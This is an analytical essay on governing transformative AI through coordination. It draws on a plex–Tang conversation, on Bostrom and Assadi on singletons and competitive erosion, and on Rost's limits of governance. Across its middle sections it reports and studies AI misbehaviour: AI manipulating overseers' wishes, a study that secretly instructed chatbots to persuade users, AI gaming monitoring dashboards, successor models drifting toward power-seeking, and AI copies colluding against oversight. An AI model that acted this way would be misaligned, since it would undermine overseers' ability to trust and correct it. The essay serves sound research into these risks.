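# Whether Coordination-Based Governance Can Cope with Transformative AI

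## What it means to steer the future, and to do it by coordination

Coordination-based governance means managing shared dangers through agreements, norms and institutions among independent parties, with no single ruler above them. Arms-control treaties work this way, and so do fisheries that the fishers police themselves. AI risk researchers disagree about whether such arrangements could survive AI systems much more capable than any human.

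Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister (2016–2024), and plex, a pseudonymous AI safety researcher, discussed this in October 2025 (plex and Tang, 2025, *2025 10 20 conversation with plex*). They want much the same thing, which plex described as "a stable system at the top" that prevents very bad outcomes and leaves room below for many ways of life. They disagree about whether anyone can reach it from the bottom up. Tang would first bring today's systems, such as recommendation algorithms, under civic control, then use them to help communities coordinate, and only then build local AI stewards that each care about one community. plex likes all of this except the stewards, doubts that a powerful AI would stay limited to one community, and thinks a theory of alignment that holds at any level of capability has to come first. Neither dismisses the other's work, and both would consider it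 a good outcome if humanity became coordinated enough to notice that the next step was unsafe and then not take it.

### The terms

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition comes from Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Stanford's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) restates it and adds that the change happens over a much shorter time, which matters a good deal for governance. Farming, by comparison, took thousands of years to spread.

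*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This is a claim about ability, where "transformative" is a claim about effects, and the two can come apart. A very large number of AI systems no cleverer than a good engineer could remake an economy, while one superintelligent system in a sealed laboratory would change little until somebody used it. (Tang also applies the word to human communities that coordinate well enough to think together, which can confuse a reader of the transcript.)

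To *steer* is to choose among possible long-run futures and have the choice take effect and last. This is hard. People have eradicated smallpox and walked on the Moon, but a world of nuclear weapons, social media and climate change is probably not what people in the 1870s hoped to leave their great-great-grandchildren, as Cotton-Barratt and Douglas (2024) point out in *The Choice Transition*. For what they call deliberate steering, an agent or coalition needs enough power, enough foresight to shape new forces as they emerge, significant concern for the long run, and the ability to coordinate on what it thinks good. They judge that the world as a whole falls far short on each of the last three. Steerers need control over which large social forces arise next, but they don't need to be omnipotent. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas allow that a robust enough ideology might have managed to steer a pre-industrial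 civilisation that was still, in many ways, at the mercy of nature.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be a state, an alliance or an AI. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A *multipolar world* has several powerful actors, none of which can overrule the rest.

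*Pluralism* is the view that power and values should stay spread among many groups. Tang's *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* describes a related idea, Plurality, in which differences between people fuel cooperation. Pluralists tend to favour a multipolar world, but such a world need not be pluralist. Five AI systems could divide the Earth among themselves and leave humans no power. A singleton could house many different people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and Bostrom adds that a superintelligent one might be almost undetectable in daily life. Such a singleton would meet the pluralist demand that values be widely spread, but it would still hold final power in one place.

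### Three questions about steering

When people ask whether "we" will control the future, they often run three questions together:

- Can anyone steer at all?
- Can humanity do so jointly?
- Would the result be good?

An immortal dictator, one of the possibilities Cotton-Barratt and Douglas list, would steer the future without humanity taking part. In their account, humanity steers jointly if many people with different preferences can foresee disruptive dynamics and agree to head them off. This does not require a single will or a vote on everything, and people can still make most decisions individually. A liberal democracy with a sufficiently well-informed electorate would qualify.

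A compromise can count as a choice. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, contrasts a chosen future with an "evolutionary" one, in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A future counts as chosen if the dominant actors might have bargained their way to it in advance, even if it leaves nobody fully satisfied. Otherwise, no treaty could count as steering. But a deal among three governments and four companies would pass this test even if most people alive had no say in it, so passing the test doesn't show that humanity chose jointly.

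Whether humanity steers the future is a separate question from whether that future is good. The EA Forum's entry on dystopia gives the philosopher Toby Ord's three types of permanent dystopia, which he sorts by how many of the people living in them want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, which is the type one would expect if nobody steered. In an enforced dystopia, such as that of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, some people want it and impose it on the rest. Most people want a desired dystopia, so humanity could steer there together and still lose most of what was valuable. A future that nobody steered could also turn out well. Assadi defines an evolutionary future without calling it bad, and observes that the present world contains many good things although evolutionary processes produced much of it.

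Some writers treat the ability to steer as the goal and leave the destination open. *What sort of post superintelligence society should we aim for?* uses "viatopia" for a society that has whatever it needs to steer itself towards a truly wonderful outcome, without a fixed picture of the end state. This approach assumes that people who can steer will mostly steer well. Ord's desired dystopia is one reason it could fail, and ignorance is another. Assadi notes that choosing the future would require knowing a great deal about the long-run consequences of different actions, and doubts whether anyone can. Even perfectly coordinated parties could agree on something whose effects none of them foresaw.

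### Where coordination ends and a singleton begins

The definition of coordination-based governance has parts that can occur separately, and four cases help show which ones matter.

A treaty with inspectors is the clearest example of steering by coordination. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power, and it withholds that help from countries it finds to be seeking weapons in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency has no army, and a state that defies it loses aid and perhaps access to markets but remains a state. Some groups coordinate without outside inspectors. Assadi retells political economist Elinor Ostrom's account of the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, who had a problem with overfishing in the 1970s. They capped the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots far enough apart not to interfere with each other, drew lots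 for starting places, and moved along one spot each day. The fishers watched one another, so no outsider had to enforce the rules.

A market also has independent parties, many agreements and no ruler, but nobody in it manages the shared danger. Each trade suits the two people who make it, but the combined result may suit nobody. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas give the example of factory farming, which grew out of individual tastes for meat and which many people find repugnant. A market by itself is therefore not coordination-based governance, though it can be a tool of it if parties set one up to deal with a common problem, as when governments cap pollution and let firms trade the permits. Assadi makes the same distinction by asking whether somebody set up the competition deliberately or whether it emerged from uncoordinated actions.

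A federation that can tax its members is harder to classify. Bostrom lists taxation among a singleton's powers, but a regional federation with strong neighbours is only one more actor in a multipolar world. Bostrom would not call even a government of the whole Earth a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. If the federation does cover everybody, what matters most is whether a member can refuse to pay, or leave, and survive. Assadi applies the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state, a community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate violence in a territory, to the United States under the Articles of Confederation, between 1781 and 1789, and cannot tell whether it was one state or many. Congress could not levy taxes in those years and had to ask the states for money, which they often did not send. A worldwide confederation of that type would be just as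 hard to classify, but one with a treasury and an army that no group of members could resist would clearly be a single state.

A world state with such an army is a singleton, whether it is a dictatorship or a democratic republic. Good elections make it a better singleton, but it still isn't coordination among independent parties, because the parties can no longer refuse.

So coordination ends roughly where one agency can impose its decisions on any member or group of members and can stop them from recovering the ability to refuse. This ability comes in degrees, so the boundary is only approximate, and Assadi says it may be fuzzy.

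The worst case for this line is an alliance whose members cannot break their agreements. Bostrom imagines a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents have adopted it and can monitor compliance well enough, holdouts do better by joining, and the code spreads to everyone. Nobody rules this world, but Bostrom still counts it as a singleton if the code is prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour worldwide. By the EA Forum's definition, humanity is also a singleton if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent.

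plex and Tang ran into the same difficulty by way of science fiction. The Culture, in Iain M. Banks's novels, is a civilisation run by many artificial Minds with nobody in charge of them. plex nevertheless models it as "a kind of singleton", on the grounds that the Minds have in effect merged their values and would unite to stop any one of them that started doing something repulsive. Tang, who wants moral questions settled at each level up but never at the very top, agreed that a well-governed community still loses if an aggressor turns up and nobody can punish it. Some of their disagreement about the destination is therefore verbal. An alliance of this kind is coordination if one asks how it came about, and a singleton if one asks what it is able to do.

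How much an agreement covers and who can change its terms help to sort the cases in between. A pact that only bans engineered pandemics, even irrevocably, does not turn its members into a single goal-directed agent, although whoever enforces it must be strong enough to stop anyone from overturning it. If the living members can amend the terms by consent, they keep power. If nobody can, the original signatories have chosen for everyone who comes later, and the result is *lock-in*, the fixing of values or institutions so firmly that they last for a very long time. It seems reasonable to call a narrow, amendable pact coordination and a sweeping, irrevocable one a singleton, though many arrangements will fall between the two. Defenders of coordination can therefore answer the standard complaint that parties break agreements by making agreements harder to break, but if they go too far, the result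 is no longer coordination.

### Domination and competitive erosion

The researcher Nora Ammann describes two ways humanity could lose the ability to steer its future. In *domination*, one actor or a tightly knit coalition gets so far ahead that it can impose its will on everyone else, so it steers instead of humanity as a whole. The actor might be a misaligned AI, or a human group that uses AI to project its power. In *competitive erosion*, nobody gets that far ahead and nobody steers, while competition gradually eliminates whatever doesn't help actors win, such as safety work, leisure or human involvement in decisions. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it, and no large enough group can agree to stop.

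Ammann worries seriously about both erosion and tyranny, and finds the balance between them delicate. The obvious remedies conflict. Halting erosion requires an authority that can forbid advantageous practices everywhere and for a long time, and a would-be tyrant needs the same power. Assadi warns that moving towards a world government to stop erosion raises the risk of global tyranny, and quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind, because it would have no rivals.

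Guarding against domination makes erosion harder to prevent. Spreading AI capabilities widely, keeping any central body weak, and keeping several actors near the frontier all make it harder to seize power. But these measures also increase the number of parties who must agree before anyone can safely slow down, and any one of them can gain by holding out. The race may not stay close either, because a competitor who abandons every scruple may eventually win outright, in which case erosion leads to domination.

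Competition is itself one of the protections against tyranny, so the conflict goes deeper than a clash of policies. Bostrom lists what limits the damage when a single state goes bad today: rivals overtake or invade it, some of its people emigrate, technology developed elsewhere filters in, and more successful societies serve as a model for reform. None of these would limit the damage from a bad singleton. But the threat of being overtaken or invaded also forces states to give up things they value in order to keep up. Weakening that pressure would give decent states more freedom to be decent, but it would also let bad regimes last longer.

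Coordination appeals to people who take both dangers seriously because it seems to limit competition without requiring a ruler. Ammann proposes one form of it, coalitions of humans and AI systems that can easily make mutually beneficial deals, and Assadi suggests that promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising than promoting world government. But coordination does not fully escape the tension. Somebody could seize control of the inspectors, monitoring systems and means of punishing defectors, and would gain more power if these worked well.

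## Why humans may lose the ability to steer more capable agents

In the conversation that plex and Tang published, plex asked what would stop humans, in a world shared with much more capable AI systems, from losing influence until they could no longer sustain themselves. plex expects that by default nothing would. The loss might take only a few years and would need no coup, because people would hand over one decision after another whenever it was convenient and helped them win. plex's reasons came up piecemeal over an hour, but they amount to five premises:

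1. A stronger agent sees further ahead, and steers towards situations in which it can steer still better.
2. AI systems with fewer limits earn more, so money and influence flow to them.
3. Parties can break an agreement by degrees, and hiding a partial breach costs less than detecting it.
4. Once an AI shapes what people see and want, their instructions stop carrying their own intentions.
5. Each generation of AI helps build the next, and may lose a good trait without anyone noticing.

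### Premise 1: stronger agents pull ahead

plex thinks of an agent as something that looks over the possible futures and heads for the ones it prefers. Some of those futures leave the agent with more money, more computing power or better forecasts, which improve its next choice, so a lead tends to grow. This holds for almost any goal. The article *Instrumental convergence* imagines a very complicated game that opens with a choice between gathering more resources later and never gathering any more. One can guess which option a skilled player would take without knowing anything else about the player's plan. If humans live alongside greatly superhuman agents and no strong principles protect them, plex expects the humans to be crushed out fairly quickly.

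Tang called this argument largely orthogonal and pointed to symbiogenesis, in which a larger organism absorbs a smaller one as a working part of itself. Mitochondria, for example, descend from free-living bacteria. A mitochondrion still has agency in some sense, although the cell represents it to the outside world. Tang later cited the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that wheat domesticated farmers as much as farmers domesticated wheat. Tang takes this as a model of how a slower community can align a faster one.

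plex replied that humans would be an unnecessary appendage, and that the larger agents which cut human input out of their decisions would beat those which kept it. Rules wouldn't help much if the agents were still competing for power. If every AI-run ship had to carry 100,000 conscious humans, each would carry them in the cheapest way that satisfied the rule.

Tang's other reply was that humans need not be the weaker party, since well-coordinated communities are already a kind of superintelligence. AI would serve them as a team coach does, with a duty to the relationships between people. Tang drew on "coherent blended volition", AI researcher Ben Goertzel's 2012 idea that people get better over time at finding arrangements they can all live with. plex asked whether a person alive today would be horrified by the result after two hundred years. Tang answered that people from two hundred years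 ago might feel the same about us. plex thought those people would only be confused, and expected blended volitions to become much more alien than that unless something protected individual agency. Afterwards, plex wanted to check whether that intuition was right.

Both of Tang's biological examples depend on need. A cell dies without its mitochondria and a farming society starves without its crops, so the faster party can't drop the slower one. AI companies today need customers, workers and legal permission, but a superintelligence might not need anything from people that it couldn't get more easily elsewhere. The examples support Tang only as long as that dependence lasts. Plex's premise gives the direction of change but not its speed. Foresight helps less where events are hard to predict, and clever people don't generally end up owning everything, partly because nobody is cleverer than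 everyone around them combined. The premise is strongest where one agent, or several acting as one, can outthink everybody else combined.

### Premise 2: money flows to systems with fewer limits

Tang hopes to make it common knowledge that steerable, bounded systems (AIs limited by design to a particular task, place or community) offer better returns. Investors would then avoid unbounded systems, and building them would look as irresponsible as manufacturing Freon, which damaged the ozone layer. plex thinks bounded systems don't offer better returns. On this view, the fewer limits a company puts on its AI, the more it will earn, up to the point where the system kills everyone, and even then it would in some sense be making more profit. plex also thinks people gave up Freon because they had reasonably good replacements and faced enough pressure, and that nobody has ever held back a technology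 as economically and strategically important as AI.

Tang disputed the history, since the Montreal Protocol set its deadline before the replacements were commercially viable. Tang also observed that most AI systems that make money today need to be somewhat steerable and bounded, and that most manufacturers would at least say they were limiting the harm they do to others. plex agreed that manufacturers would say this but thought it wouldn't be enough. People like to stay in control, but many would also tell an AI, "Please make me a billion-dollar company. Go do it yourself."

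Part of the problem is that boundedness and steerability are different properties. A bounded system takes on only certain work, while a steerable one accepts correction. Customers want an assistant that can do more kinds of work and does what they ask, so the market discourages bounds but rewards steerability, at least where customers can tell the difference. It does much less for everyone else, because a firm whose AI harms the public loses little unless the law makes the firm pay. plex is probably right that profit alone will not keep AI bounded. Tang's economics could still work if regulation changed what was profitable, but then regulation would be the main thing keeping AI bounded.

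### Premise 3: partial defection is hard to see

Tang thinks the disagreement is about how many of the main players must follow the rules to be able to police the rest. Tang considers the problem almost trivial in a defence-dominant world, where protecting something is easier than taking or destroying it. In the actual world, Tang would first establish norms among communities that can defend themselves, then have the larger players extend those norms to technologies that favour attack.

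plex thinks that a single large defector is enough to lose the game, and that defection is a spectrum. Every step towards a stronger and less bounded system improves a party's chance of coming out on top, and finding out how far someone has gone is much more expensive than concealing it. Tang recalled a game by the researcher Shahar Avin in which nobody can tell from the first few moves whether a player is defecting, because the moves make sense either way. plex doesn't suspect the leaders of the big AI companies of a plot. They mostly believe they are serving the greater good or choosing the least bad option, while people throughout the system pass decisions to AI because that is easiest.

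Tang's remedy is to make human preferences impossible to overlook, for example with local dashboards that track polarisation minute by minute, so everyone can see when automated systems start to diverge from what people want. plex replied that this would make the good period last longer, but that a capable enough AI would eventually learn to improve the numbers while actual conditions got worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Because AI progress accelerates, a dashboard that kept working up to a much higher level of capability might delay this only briefly.

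plex gave no evidence for the general claim about costs, and it seems unlikely to hold for every kind of breach. An agreement might forbid releasing a certain product, which outsiders can see. It would be much harder to enforce a rule that boards must not rely too heavily on their AI's advice. Nobody would have to conceal that breach, since the board itself might not know when it had crossed the line. The premise therefore bites hardest on exactly the gradual handover that plex fears most, and less on agreements about things that inspectors can count.

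### Premise 4: instructions stop carrying people's intentions

According to plex, a very capable AI with any preferences of its own can feed people information that leads them to ask for what it already preferred. People would still give orders, and the AI would still obey them. Tang replied that this is arguably already happening with "parasitic" recommendation systems. plex agreed, but thought it would get much worse with a superintelligent agent. Both concluded that people who cannot align today's recommendation systems should not move on to anything stronger. Since they largely agree, what matters is the size of the effect, which two studies from 2026 help to measure for current chatbots.

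Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI against people who persuade for sport or for a living. In three of their four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it by text for around a quarter of an hour with an AI or a human (nobody told them which), and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Relative to that group, AI moved opinion by about 13 points, more than any class of human persuader:

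| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

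Volume seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants could barely tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had made things up.

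In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had previously raised funds for the charity. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. But five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations also disappeared within about five months.

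In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some users' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everybody) whenever a natural opening arose, at most once per session. Other users kept a normal chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on the policy, these effects amount to 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

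The two studies seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much people change their views once they are in a sustained conversation about an issue. Velez and colleagues also measured whether such a conversation happens, and it mostly didn't. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations with the instructed chatbot, and four in ten users never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Differences in the people or the technology can't explain the contrast, because the open conversation produced a large effect in the same sample.

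The rarity of the argument only partly explains the small stealth effect. Adjusting for users who never encountered the argument doubles the effect to 0.068, which is still less than a fifth of the open one. Stealth conversations also contained less about basic income, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that mentioned it, compared with 212 in the open chat. Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey. The adjusted effect was 0.14 among people who had an opening in the last 24 hours, although Velez and colleagues warn against interpreting that comparison causally.

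Neither study tests plex's premise directly. The researchers chose the AI's goals, the models were far from superintelligent, and changing someone's opinion of one policy is a long way from replacing what they want. But together the studies suggest who is most exposed to AI persuasion. A voter who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday gives it little chance to persuade them, whereas an official who spends hours discussing with an AI whether that same AI is safe to release is having the sort of long, fact-heavy conversation in which AI persuades best. Hackenburg and colleagues mention AI auditors among the people a misaligned system might influence. An AI that selected the news, or drafted the options put before a minister, could also influence people without waiting for them to raise a subject. I therefore take the premise seriously for overseers and decision-makers well before superintelligence,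 and much less so for the general public using today's chatbots. Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies might be an easy partial defence.

The stealth experiment also bears on the earlier premises. Users of the instructed chatbot were slightly more likely to think it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, though they sent about as many messages as other users. This gives a little support to Tang's argument about the economics of steerable systems. Covert persuasion is also a kind of defection that may well be easier to detect than to hide. Velez and colleagues point out that it has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so auditors could send the chatbot the same prompts over time and look for changes.

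### Premise 5: good traits get lost between generations

plex's example is a developer who uses Claude 7 to build Claude 8 and accidentally removes some of what made Claude 7 friendly. Keeping each step of self-improvement stable is known as the tiling problem. If a developer misses one step, a system might start to seek power in the background, and a few generations later much more capable systems would not deeply care about human values. This is why plex wants a general theory of alignment to come first.

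Tang agreed that a low probability of failure isn't good enough. In Tang's view, the rules for each step should make such a failure impossible, and no coalition should be able to manipulate them, even one whose members are otherwise aligned. plex accepted this as one interpretation of robustness. The standard is very demanding, so Tang's reply concedes a good deal. Tang also had hopes for simulations such as Metta, which includes a scenario where "Clips" try to turn everything into paperclips and "Cogs" try to stop them. plex thought these could provide useful data, but that toy systems differ too much from capable ones that know they could defeat their makers.

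Small risks add up over generations. If each step preserved a trait with 95% probability, the trait would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten steps. This assumes that nobody repairs the damage, and a trustworthy AI would presumably help its developers look for faults in its successor. They would need to find faults faster than new ones appear. But *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares training an AI to writing a contract, which can never cover every case, so the designer can't be sure what the system is optimising. A developer who cannot fully specify a good trait will also struggle to test whether the next model still has it. How often training preserves such traits is an empirical question that plex's premise doesn't settle.

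### What would remain if alignment worked

Even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, companies would still gain by giving their systems fewer limits and would still find it hard to check on one another. Obedient AI might make this worse, because owners would feel safer delegating to it. The stronger agents would be the people with the best AI, and everyone else would still lose influence to them. These three premises apply to any multipolar world with large differences in capability, whether or not its AI is aligned.

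The other two concern imperfectly aligned AI. If AI were perfectly aligned, no trait would be lost between generations, and no AI would have preferences of its own to covertly add to its owner's requests. Humans could still manipulate each other. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the companies that build persuasive AI could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models.

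A single world government would have no rivals to outspend it or cheat on it, but it would still depend on AI advisers that could shape its wishes, and it would still use each generation of AI to build the next. The risks of manipulation and of traits being lost between generations are therefore no reason to prefer a single government to a coalition. The case against coordination in particular rests on competition and hidden defection. Accordingly, plex asks for both a theory of alignment and a system at the top that can punish defectors, since either alone would leave part of the problem unsolved.

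### Government assumes comparable minds

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) draws on political theory to raise a similar worry. Rost argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those who are governed have roughly comparable minds. John Rawls wanted political power to rest on reasons that citizens could assess. Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if they can contest the power that others have over them, which requires being able to recognise arbitrary uses of it. Joseph Raz allows people to obey an authority whose reasoning they don't understand, provided they can judge its track record.

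To test the assumption, Rost imagines a superintelligent AI with a limited public role, such as checking compliance with a treaty. Human institutions keep all other powers, can override or dissolve the arrangement, and have to renew it periodically. The AI at least tries to do its job. Independent states might well appoint such a monitor, so the case matters for coordination-based governance too. Rost judges it by six requirements and finds that it fails four of them for reasons built into the gap in ability:

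| Requirement | What it asks | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for decisions? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Can people contest and control the authority? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Fails, but better design might help |
| Institutional resilience | Does the damage stay contained if it breaks down? | Fails, but better design might help |
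| Accountability | Can people make it answer for its actions and penalise it? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |

Rost's discussion of legitimacy distinguishes hidden reasoning from reasoning that nobody could follow. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit further crimes, although its developer kept the method secret. Disclosure could have solved that problem, but it would not help with an AI whose reasoning was beyond human understanding. Good behaviour by the AI would not be enough for non-domination either, because by Pettit's standard a kind master still dominates anyone who cannot stop him. Subsidiarity would fail gradually, as legislatures saw the AI doing well and voted to give it one task after another until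 human institutions had little left to do.

Rost also expects separate safeguards to fail together. A central bank that explains itself badly still has to answer to legislators, who can replace its leaders. Overseers of a superintelligent authority would be unable to evaluate its work, which they would need to do to read its explanations, question it and decide when to penalise it. This is in tension with Rost's classing accountability as a merely technical problem, a label that Rost admits may understate the difficulty.

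The resilience failure follows largely from imagining a single AI. Rost accepts that several AIs checking one another might avoid it, which is closer to what pluralists want. A broader objection is that a ruler whom nobody understands is bound to fail requirements taken from democratic theory. Rost answers that the same test gives mixed results for existing institutions such as central banks and the European Commission. This shows that the test can distinguish between institutions, but humans run all of them, so it doesn't fully answer the objection. I am more convinced by Rost's point that even someone who cares only about results needs an independent way to judge them, and an AI that understands the measures better than its overseers could shape the measures too.

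### What governing experts can teach

People already rely on doctors, engineers and central bankers whose work they can't follow. Economists study this as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal employs an agent who knows more and may want something different. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) regards this theory and the common law of agency as a robust framework for many of the problems that AI agents raise.

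The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that the large literature on agency failure has not found smarter agents to be more troublesome, other things being equal. Its models typically assume perfectly rational agents and still predict limited losses. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to run the kingdom, and doubts that the child would do worse with more capable people.

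Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, reply that principal-agent models are brittle, generally assume that someone can enforce the contract, and don't address a sudden and massive gap in intelligence. The models also measure how much agents gain from a job, but not how they use those gains afterwards. AI systems might each take an ordinary share and still accumulate more influence than humans have over time. Hanson responds that people can make this kind of complaint about any theory, and that the burden of argument falls on those who think AI is radically different.

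Hanson's young monarch is a good example, but I think it shows that the child is protected mostly by other adults, who are about as clever as the regent and have their own reasons to expose a thief. Patients likewise depend on other doctors, on courts and on published survival rates. Institutions for governing experts need rival experts who won't collude, results that outsiders can check, and penalties that hurt, but they seldom need laypeople to match the experts. This partly answers Rost, since the ruled can manage without comparable intelligence if somebody on their side has it.

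With a superintelligence, that somebody would probably have to be another AI. Hanson's own list of things that make agents harder to manage includes hidden actions, noisy information about outcomes, and easy coordination among agents. Copies of the same model might coordinate far better than jealous courtiers do. Rost suggests using several AIs that check each other and giving them only work whose outcomes people can judge. People can judge the outcomes of central banking fairly well, because anyone who buys groceries notices inflation. They may not be able to judge the work of an AI that certifies foreign laboratories as harmless, since they might discover a mistake only after the disaster that certification was supposed to prevent.

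## Why competition may decide the future without anyone choosing it

Humans could lose the ability to steer the future even if no AI ever outwitted them. If every firm and state does whatever it must to avoid falling behind, the combined result may be something none of them wanted. Assadi contrasts a chosen future with an *evolutionary future*, in which the world differs greatly and lastingly from what the dominant actors would have picked if they could have decided in advance. Competitive erosion is one way to reach such a future.

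### How farming spread

Assadi's main historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming yields more food from a piece of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win, and the hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. After thousands of years, nearly everybody was a farmer. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, and the writer Jared Diamond has called the transition humanity's worst mistake. Assadi objects that it wasn't a mistake, because no one chose it. People who disliked farming could keep foraging for a while, but they couldn't stop their neighbours from farming.

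The history blog post *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (ACOUP, 2025) likewise describes farmers displacing more thinly populated societies, often violently. But it also gives a reason not to rely too heavily on the long run. Thomas Malthus expected population to grow until it had used up any surplus, leaving people at subsistence. According to ACOUP, that long run was so long that it hardly mattered, because world population kept growing more or less continuously and farming was still spreading when the industrial revolution changed the basis of production.

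Assadi partly accepts this. Modern countries do many things that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. They can do this because they are far richer than subsistence. Technology also changes so fast that the conditions favouring certain institutions disappear before the best-adapted ones might have taken over. Neither protection has to last. If growth eventually stops, population may catch up with wealth, and if technology stops changing so fast, selection will have plenty of time to operate. AI could also speed up selection itself. Farming took millennia to spread partly because people reproduce slowly, whereas the owner of a successful AI system can copy it almost at once.

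### What could prevent it

In Assadi's model, three things could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, very strong multilateral coordination, or a defensive advantage so large that communities can safely ignore their rivals. Humanity would probably need at least one of them to choose its future, but Assadi doubts all three.

A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. No state has ever ruled the whole world, although political units have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to superpowers, which might suggest that a world state comes next. But a world state might not last, and even a million years of rule would be a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can still support life.

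Strong coordination could do the same job without a ruler. It often fails today because parties hide their strength or cannot commit to keeping their promises. Better technology might help with both problems, but it might equally help people cheat. Assadi gives the example of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers competed to write harmless-looking code that secretly misbehaves. The task that year was to write a program for disarmament inspections that compared a measurement of an object with a trusted reference and reported whether the object was a nuclear weapon. The winning program could be made to accept an object with very little fissile material as a warhead, so a state could have got credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real warheads.

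Some futurists expect advanced AI systems to solve this by showing one another their code. Assadi isn't persuaded, because a system that resembles today's neural networks may understand its own code no better than people understand their brains. He is also unsure that people will come to want the same things. Greater wealth might make them less inclined to fight over resources, but that depends on how quickly people become satisfied with what they have, and this feature of human psychology could change.

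A strong defensive advantage would remove the need to agree. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands, distance protected the hunter-gatherers there from farming societies. Nobody knows whether future technology will offer similar protection. Communities that relied on it might have to give up consumption now for the sake of a very distant future.

Assadi turns this into a lower bound on probability. Write *G* for a world government, *C* for strong coordination and *D* for a strong defensive advantage, with ¬ meaning "no". Then:

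$$P(\text{evolutionary future}) \ge P(\neg G) \times P(\neg C \mid \neg G) \times P(\neg D \mid \neg G, \neg C)$$

Someone who gives each of the three safeguards a 50% chance of appearing when the earlier ones have failed should put at least a 12.5% probability on an evolutionary future. Getting that minimum below 1% would take about 79% confidence in each safeguard. The true probability could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition. These figures assume that humanity survives and that no uncontrolled AI seizes power first. They also depend heavily on the assumption that there is no fourth way to avoid an evolutionary future.

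### Bostrom and Alexander

Nick Bostrom raised this worry before Assadi did. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he warned against assuming that evolution will keep producing things people value just because it has before. In one of his scenarios, people have become software and can replace parts of their minds with standard modules that work better. Each replacement makes its owner more productive, and eventually the economy is thriving with nothing conscious left in it.

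Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) made the mechanism widely known. In one of its examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm that releases its waste reduces every farm's monthly earnings by $1. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone uses one, everyone earns $700. A farmer who switches off the filter earns $999 and leaves the other 999 with $699 each. Every farmer has the same incentive, and if they all switch off their filters, nobody earns anything.

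Alexander generalises from cases like this. Whenever people can sacrifice something they value for a competitive edge, those who do so prosper, and the others must follow or fail. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before, but with less of what they valued. So far, spare resources, physical limits on what people can sacrifice, and the need to please customers have reduced the damage, but technology tends to erode these protections.

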